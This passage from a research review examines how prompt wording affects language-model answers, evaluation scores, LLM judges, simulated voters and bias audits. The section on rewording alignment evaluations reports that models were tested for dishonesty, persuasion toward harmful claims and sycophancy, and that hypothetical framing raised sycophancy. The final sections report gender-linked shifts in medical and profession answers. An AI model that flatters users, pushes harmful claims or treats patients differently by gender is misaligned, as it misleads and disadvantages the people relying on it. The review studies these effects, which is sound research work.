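The models' underlying judgements were more coherent than their coded answers. When Huang let the models state a decision in their own words and had other models classify it, 97.5% of the responses contained a clear decision. For a typical model, these decisions correlated at 0.87 with the stances from the ratings. This suggests much of the bias arises when a model converts a judgement into a coded answer. Holleman located the difference between "forbid" and "allow" in people at the same step.

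All ten models are tuned, so these results don't show that tuning moved a bias from one feature to another. Cheung, Maier and Lieder traced a bias towards "no" to chatbot training, which suggests that tuning can create a bias of this kind where the base model had none.

### Different routes to the same answer

Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models, including many base and tuned pairs, by measuring how words in a question combine to influence the answer. Take the question "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?" The words "lay" and "eggs" together may support the right answer more than the sum of what each contributes alone. To measure this, they mask words and record $v$, the log odds of the right answer given the words that remain. For two words, the *interaction* is

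$$I=v(\text{both})-v(\text{first only})-v(\text{second only})+v(\text{neither})$$

If the four log odds were 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0, the interaction would be 1.5. For a larger set of words $S$, the same idea gives

$$I_S=\sum_{S'\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(S')$$

where $|S|$ is the number of words in the set. The interactions for all possible sets add up to the log odds for the full question, apart from a constant for the question with every word masked. Most are negligible. Qin and colleagues rescaled them so that the largest has a size of 1, and called those above 0.1 salient.

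They then changed the prompt's template, in one example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS", and recalculated the interactions. In that example, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer changed from "dogs", which is correct, to "chickens".

Qin and colleagues called an interaction unstable if its sign reversed or its size changed by more than a factor of two. When the answer changed, about half of the salient interactions reversed their sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% were unstable in the individual questions they plotted, as were a majority in the full dataset.

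Their overall score averages the relative change in each salient interaction:

$$\mathrm{IPS}=\text{average of}\ \frac{|I-I'|}{(|I|+|I'|)/2}$$

where $I$ and $I'$ are the values under two templates. It is 0 for no change, 0.67 if the interaction doubles and 2 if its sign reverses. The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Even the lowest score, for the tuned Qwen 2.5 72B, is what one would get if every salient interaction changed by a factor of 4.5.

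Almost every tuned model was less sensitive to wording than its base model on the ARC science questions. Tuned models also tended to be less sensitive on MMLU, on a set of open-ended requests, and in a test with paraphrases and reordered instructions. Sensitivity was also lower in larger models and when the prompt included worked examples.

Of the studies in this section, this one bears most directly on what tuning does. Unlike a comparison of probabilities, its score would stay the same if tuning only made a model surer of its answers, because that would multiply all the log odds by roughly the same number and leave their relative changes the same. Saturation alone is therefore unlikely to explain why tuned models score lower.

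However, the score can fall even if the template has as much influence as before. Suppose that changing the template lowers an interaction by 0.25 both before and after tuning. If the interaction was 0.5 before tuning, its relative change is 0.67. If tuning raises the interaction to 2.0, the relative change is only 0.13. Tuning has then made the model respond more to the question without making it less sensitive to the wording. Users would still benefit, because the answer is less likely to flip.

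Qin and colleagues credit supervised fine-tuning, but many of the tuned models also had preference training, a common problem when comparing released base and tuned models. The score also depends on how a model handles text full of mask symbols, and base and tuned models may handle such text differently for reasons unrelated to wording.

Most of the improvement was in simple interactions, which involve at most a third of the words. Interactions involving more than two thirds stayed about as unstable as before. Qin and colleagues found this surprising, since the simple interactions were already the most stable. The difference in stability may be partly arithmetic, because an interaction among $k$ words combines $2^k$ separate log odds. If a new template changed each one independently by about 0.1, a two-word interaction would change by about 0.2 and an eight-word interaction by about 1.6.

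### Distances between internal states

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked at models' internal states layer by layer. They used the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next token. If $\Delta h$ is the difference between the states for two equivalent prompts, and $g$ is the gradient (how fast the log probability of the right answer changes as the state changes), then for small differences

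$$|\Delta\ln P|\;\lesssim\;\|g\|\,\|\Delta h\|$$

where the double bars mean the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. If equivalent prompts led to nearly identical states, the right-hand side would be close to zero and the answers would have to agree.

Liu and Chu tested models with up to 4 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of several datasets, using the 12 templates from ProSA. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the states for equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. An image classifier they trained for comparison brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they spread equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them.

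The contrast with the image classifier is less clear than it looks. For the classifier, they scaled every state to a length of 1 before measuring distances, so no distance could exceed 2. The language model's distance of 70 shows that they didn't scale its states this way. If those states get longer from layer to layer, the distances between them will grow even if their directions stay equally similar.

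A large upper limit also doesn't imply a large effect. Suppose the gradient has a length of 0.05 and the states are 70 apart. The limit is then 3.5, which would allow the probability to change by a factor of 33. But the actual change depends on the direction of the difference between the states. If that difference is at right angles to the gradient, the approximation gives no change. The approximation is also reliable only for small differences, and 70 may not be small.

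Liu and Chu report two further results that support their explanation. The upper limit correlated strongly with the ProSA score, so it tracks how much the answers vary. Sensitivity also fell when they forced the two internal states to be identical at a chosen layer. This confirms that the effect of wording passes through the state they measured, which is unsurprising. Making the states identical at the last layer must make the outputs match, because the model computes the next token from that state alone.

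Sadrieh's contrastive training made the internal states for equivalent prompts more similar without forcing them to be identical, and the answers became no more stable. The training may have reduced differences in directions that hardly affect the answer but left those in directions that do affect it.

Liu and Chu don't compare base models with their tuned versions, but their models include GPT-2 and Pythia, which never had instruction tuning. If equivalent prompts also spread apart in those models, tuning isn't the cause.

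### Does it matter if the answer never changes?

Instability that never changes the answer does no harm to someone who only needs the answer. Similarly, a person might reject a job offer because of the salary on one day and because of the commute on another, but be no less firm in the decision.

The interactions that Qin and colleagues measure also don't directly describe the model's internal computation, because they are all calculated from its outputs on questions with words masked. Interactions calculated this way add up to the output for any function of the words, so the fact that they do so here doesn't show that the model computes its answer by adding them. An unstable interaction means that the template changed the model's response to some incomplete version of the question, probably one that no user would type.

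The score can also miss sensitivity that changes the answer the user sees. If a new template raised the log odds of the right answer by the same amount for every masked version of the question, the increases would cancel in the formula and no interaction would change, even if the shift were large enough to change the answer.

The best reason to care about hidden instability is that it might predict visible changes later. Across the 50 models, those with less stable interactions also gave less consistent answers. But this correlation is between models, and a user needs to know about individual questions. A useful test would take questions on which a model gave the same answer under five templates, rank them by how stable their interactions were, and then try twenty new templates. If the answers with less stable interactions changed more often, the measure would help identify fragile answers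 that had looked consistent under the first five templates.

Instability also matters when explaining an answer. An auditor might conclude from one prompt that a model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's debts. That explanation might not hold under another template, even if the model rejects the application again.

Saturation is more concerning than unstable interactions. A model that looks stable on clear-cut questions can still reverse its answer to a close one when the wording changes, and people often consult a model because they find a question close. Displaced bias matters most to researchers who rely on one test and treat a pass as proof of consistency.

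### Telling removal from hiding

A comparison of a base model with its tuned version could distinguish these possibilities if it measured more than the average change in probability. With forced-choice scoring, the three-number description predicts the following changes from the base model to the tuned one:

| What tuning did | Probability gap on clear-cut questions | Flips of the likelier answer on close questions | Log-odds gap |
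|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced susceptibility $m$ | Smaller | Fewer | Smaller |
| Reduced the width $s$ | Smaller | Unchanged | Larger |
| Displaced the bias | Smaller for the wording change tested | Fewer for that change, more for another | Smaller for that change, larger for another |

The probability gap on clear-cut questions shrinks in every row, so a test that reports only this gap can't distinguish between the rows. If tuning reduced both $m$ and $s$, as reasoning did in Haiku 4.5, there would be fewer flips but the log-odds gap could stay the same.

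The hard part is finding close questions for both models. A question that is close for the base model may be easy for the tuned one, so each model needs its own set as well as a shared one. The researcher should pick the questions with one group of wordings and measure sensitivity with another. Otherwise some questions will look close only because of the wordings used to pick them. Asking for ratings, as Huang did, may not work with a base model that rarely follows such instructions. The log odds of two fixed options are available for both models, although they give only $\theta/s$ and $m/s$.

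Measuring at many points in training would also show when a change happened. Huang and Zhang describe a companion study that does this for user pushback, with 741 checkpoints from 30 open model families. Testing the same checkpoints with rewordings could show whether visible sensitivity drops at the same time as answers become firmer.

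## How much wording still matters in deployed models

Tests of deployed models measure how much wording still matters to users after current post-training. They don't show how much post-training changed that sensitivity, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic seldom release the base models behind their products. Comparing deployed models with each other doesn't isolate the effect of post-training either, because they also differ in size, training data and how much they reason before answering.

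Two estimates from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) attribute roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models' results to changes that preserve a question's meaning. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models from 2025, the share was above 25%. Messing puts the share at 2.7% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and finds that wording alone explains less than 0.5% on a safety benchmark. The estimates differ even on MMLU, which is one of two benchmarks where Romanou and colleagues put the share above half.

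### Shares of different totals

Romanou and colleagues analyse single answers from one model. If $\bar Y_i$ is the share of versions of question $i$ that the model gets right, the variance of its right-or-wrong answers splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i(\bar Y_i)}_{\text{questions}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar Y_i(1-\bar Y_i)}_{\text{wording}}$$

A question the model gets right in every version adds nothing to the second sum. One it gets right in nine versions out of ten adds 0.09, and one it gets right in half adds 0.25. The published share is the second sum divided by the total.

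Messing's percentages are shares of the variance of a benchmark's average score, and averaging shrinks some components of variance more than others. Suppose half of the variance in single answers comes from differences between questions, and the other half from wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others. In an average over 200 questions with four wordings each, the question component shrinks by a factor of 200 and the wording component by a factor of 800. Wording's share falls from 50% to 20%, even though the model is as sensitive to wording as before.

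Messing's MMLU analysis used 200 questions, four wordings and three models, which allows a rough conversion. Leaving out random variation between runs, wording would account for at most about 9% of the variance in one model's single answers. It would reach 9% only if the whole 2.7% came from wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others. The different totals therefore explain only part of the gap.

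Random variation may explain some of the rest. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so an answer that changed by chance counts as an effect of wording. They therefore describe their shares as upper bounds. Messing ran each prompt eight times, and averaging nearly removes this noise.

### Typos, padding and a missing instruction

The two studies also changed different things. Messing reworded the instruction but kept the exam question, the answer format and the scoring the same. Accuracy across the four wordings ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%.

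Romanou and colleagues edited the questions themselves. They added typos and stray spaces, deleted common words, and split or merged words. They also padded the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, added personas or emotional phrases, and had GPT-4o write paraphrases. The typo setting was severe, giving each word a 50% chance of an error. This table shows how many points of accuracy the most harmful change in each group cost, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

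| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding | Added personas and phrases | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases lowered the scores of all these models except GPT-5 by less than a point. A version of the test with only paraphrases would probably have produced much smaller shares, though not necessarily tiny ones, because many individual answers can change without changing the average. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may even make questions easier by standardising the language.

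GPT-5's losses are oddly similar across edits. Ten different edits, from paraphrases to extra spaces around punctuation, each lowered its score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, while padding barely lowered it. This suggests a common cause other than the edits themselves, perhaps a difference in how the runs were set up, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

Some of the other large drops probably come from unusable answers. The program accepted only an option letter inside a special tag. When the prompt contained worked examples and the padding was quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, well below chance, so it must often have failed to produce a readable answer. In programming tasks, answers also became unusable when an edit split a word in the prompt, because models copied the broken word into their code, which then failed to run.

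Messing faced the same problem but made the opposite choice, excluding a fifth wording of the MMLU instruction because it changed the required answer format. That wording left out the request to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until the program cut them off. Keeping it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion is right for a study of rewording that preserves intent, since a letter is not the only good answer when the instruction doesn't require one. But a developer who forgets to ask for a letter will still get the bad results.

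Romanou and colleagues used a judge model to check that their edits kept the original meaning, and it found only five failures among 2,400 of the riskiest edits. However, the judge disagreed with human annotators on 6% of cases, so people might have rejected several times as many edits.

Reasoning did little to reduce the effect of damaged text on Claude Opus 4.5. With typos, deleted words and extra spaces, it lost an average of 2.8 points when it answered directly and 2.4 when it reasoned step by step first. A single type of change to the text also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

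### Rewording the judge's instructions

The figure of under 0.5% comes from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and concerns the prompts given to models that judge whether responses are safe. Messing had three of these models judge each of 141 responses that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two other models had given to 36 test prompts. Only the judges' instructions varied, so the result can't show whether a chatbot becomes less safe when a user rephrases a dangerous request.

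Even for the judges, 0.5% understates the total effect of wording, because it covers only the effect that a wording has on all three judges alike. The interaction between wording and judge accounts for another 12.4%. For example, a new instruction might make one judge stricter and another more lenient, and the two changes would largely cancel in the average. By comparison, differences between the judges account for 43.8%, and differences in how they treat particular responses account for 16.7%.

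Averaging also lowers the 12.4% figure. Messing's formula divides the interaction by the number of wordings times the number of judges, which is 15 if the shares describe the full design of five wordings and three judges. An evaluator who uses one judge and one instruction doesn't get this reduction. Rescaling the published shares to that simpler design makes the interaction the largest single component, at more than 40% of the variance. The "under 0.5%" figure therefore does not mean that one judge prompt is as good as another.

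Messing projects that using three wordings and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% and take nine times as many calls as the simplest design. The full design, with five wordings and eight repeats, would take 120 times as many calls as the simplest design and cut the error by only about another 5%.

### Simulated voters

Wording can matter more when a model stands in for survey respondents, because the questions have no right answer that would keep its responses consistent. Researchers also make many choices when they produce a simulated sample. *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models* lists the model, the sampling settings, the prompt format and the amount of demographic detail. If a researcher reports only one combination, readers cannot tell whether another would have given a different result.

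A *specification curve* reports the range of results from running many defensible combinations of settings. *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, by Crainic, Yee and Koh, applied the method to six models and three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The study varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the tone of the system prompt, the temperature and the number of worked examples.

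The difference between simulated Democrats and Republicans pointed the expected way in 95% of specifications for two of the questions and 83% for the third. However, on the questions considered well posed, the simulated gap was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as the gap among real voters. A researcher could therefore use almost any prompt to learn which party favours a policy more, but still get a poor estimate of the size of the difference.

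Framing mattered most on gun control, where it explained 16.0% of the variance in answers, compared with 6.5% for the choice of model. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. Framing is a broader change than paraphrasing, and people's answers about gun control may legitimately depend on it, so the 16.0% isn't an estimate of sensitivity to rewording that preserves intent.

The same problem affects comparisons between two versions of a product or message. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) describes how simulated respondents' answers vary systematically across equivalent prompts. If each version is tested with only one prompt, an ordinary significance test can't separate the effects of that prompt's wording from the respondents' opinions.

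### Yes, no or neither

Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) ran a purer test of paraphrasing in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*. They wrote 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each and had people check the paraphrases. They then asked five models, using deterministic settings, to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither".

DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the most stable answers, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to phrasing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered consistently but disagreed with the other models more often. Neither stability nor agreement between models shows that an answer is good.

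Alhetelah and Ahmad's comparison can't establish their conclusion that alignment strategies and reasoning design matter more than size. The five models come from five developers and differ in age, training data and much else, and the experiment included no base models. A model could also score well by answering "Neither" to anything controversial, which preference training might well encourage. Consistency under paraphrase is also only one kind of stability. The frontier models Huang tested changed their moral verdicts when the answer word or label changed.

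### Rewording alignment evaluations

Tests of a model's honesty or other safety-relevant behaviour often rely on one fixed set of prompts. A five-day experiment in July 2026 tested whether rewording those prompts changes the results. It measured honesty, willingness to persuade people of harmful claims, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in 14 models. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each prompt, ranging from surface changes such as typos and formatting to deeper ones such as tone, sentiment and framing.

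No type of change consistently had the largest effect across the three tests, and effects on one model usually did not appear in others. The experimenters had expected deeper changes to have larger effects and more capable models to be more stable, but the data supported neither expectation.

The clearest exception was hypothetical framing, which raised sycophancy scores. The effect was larger in less capable models, though a few older Llama models account for much of that pattern. The framing may also change the request, since advice that would be reckless in a real situation can be harmless in an imaginary one. With 26 variations and three tests, a few apparent effects would turn up by chance.

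There was better evidence that rewording affects scores, even if the direction is unpredictable. In the sycophancy test, scores for nearly all the models changed more between wordings than between repeats of the same prompt. This was less clear in the other two tests. But the experiment used only two or three original prompts per test, so it is weak evidence of how alignment evaluations behave in general. Running each variation four times doesn't make up for that, for the same reason that more calls can't make up for too few questions in a split ballot.

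### Rewording as a control

Sensitivity to wording also complicates experiments that measure other things. To test whether a medical model treats men and women differently, a researcher might change "he" to "she" in a patient's description and count how often the diagnosis changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) did this with 919 exam questions in which the patient's gender should not matter. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed its answer on 14.9% of them.

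When another model paraphrased one sentence without changing the gender, the answer changed on 14.1% of the questions. Most of the changes that look like gender bias could therefore be the model's ordinary response to any edit.

This comparison is the *paraphrase control*. For each prompt, the researcher measures how far the answer moves after the targeted change, $d(p_i,p_i')$, and after a paraphrase, $d(p_i,p_i'')$, and tests whether the average of

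$$\Delta_i=d(p_i,p_i')-d(p_i,p_i'')$$

is above zero. The paraphrase should alter about as much text as the targeted change. In another medical test, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens that a paraphrase changed went from 5% to 60%. A heavy paraphrase would therefore hide a real effect of a one-word change, and a light one would exaggerate the effect of a long edit.

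Running the same prompt twice is a weaker control than paraphrasing it, because it measures random variation but not sensitivity to wording. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, estimates its baseline this way, running each of 500 patient descriptions through Gemini 3 Flash twice. Yang and colleagues tried both controls on MedPerturb, a benchmark that alters patients' gender or style of writing. Of 24 combinations of alteration, question and model, 14 had effects larger than sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 effects did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing.

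Gender could have an effect even though the difference between 14.9% for gender and 14.1% for the paraphrase control was not statistically significant. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +3 points for that difference, so gender could be responsible for a few extra changes per hundred questions. In a 70-billion-parameter model, both rates were about half as high, at 7.4% for gender and 6.0% for paraphrases, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038). The model's lower sensitivity to wording made a small effect of gender easier to detect.

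Comparing how often answers change can also miss a bias in one direction. Suppose paraphrases flip 14% of treatment decisions, half towards treatment and half away from it, while changing men to women also flips 14%, all away from treatment. The flip rates are the same, but only the second pattern disadvantages women.

Yang and colleagues used short biographies of professors and nurses to measure both how often Qwen3 32B's answers flipped and in which direction its probabilities shifted. Changing the gender of the person in a biography flipped the model's choice of profession only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing the biography did. But changing a man to a woman lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average. The model usually gave one profession such a high probability that a shift of this size rarely changed its answer.
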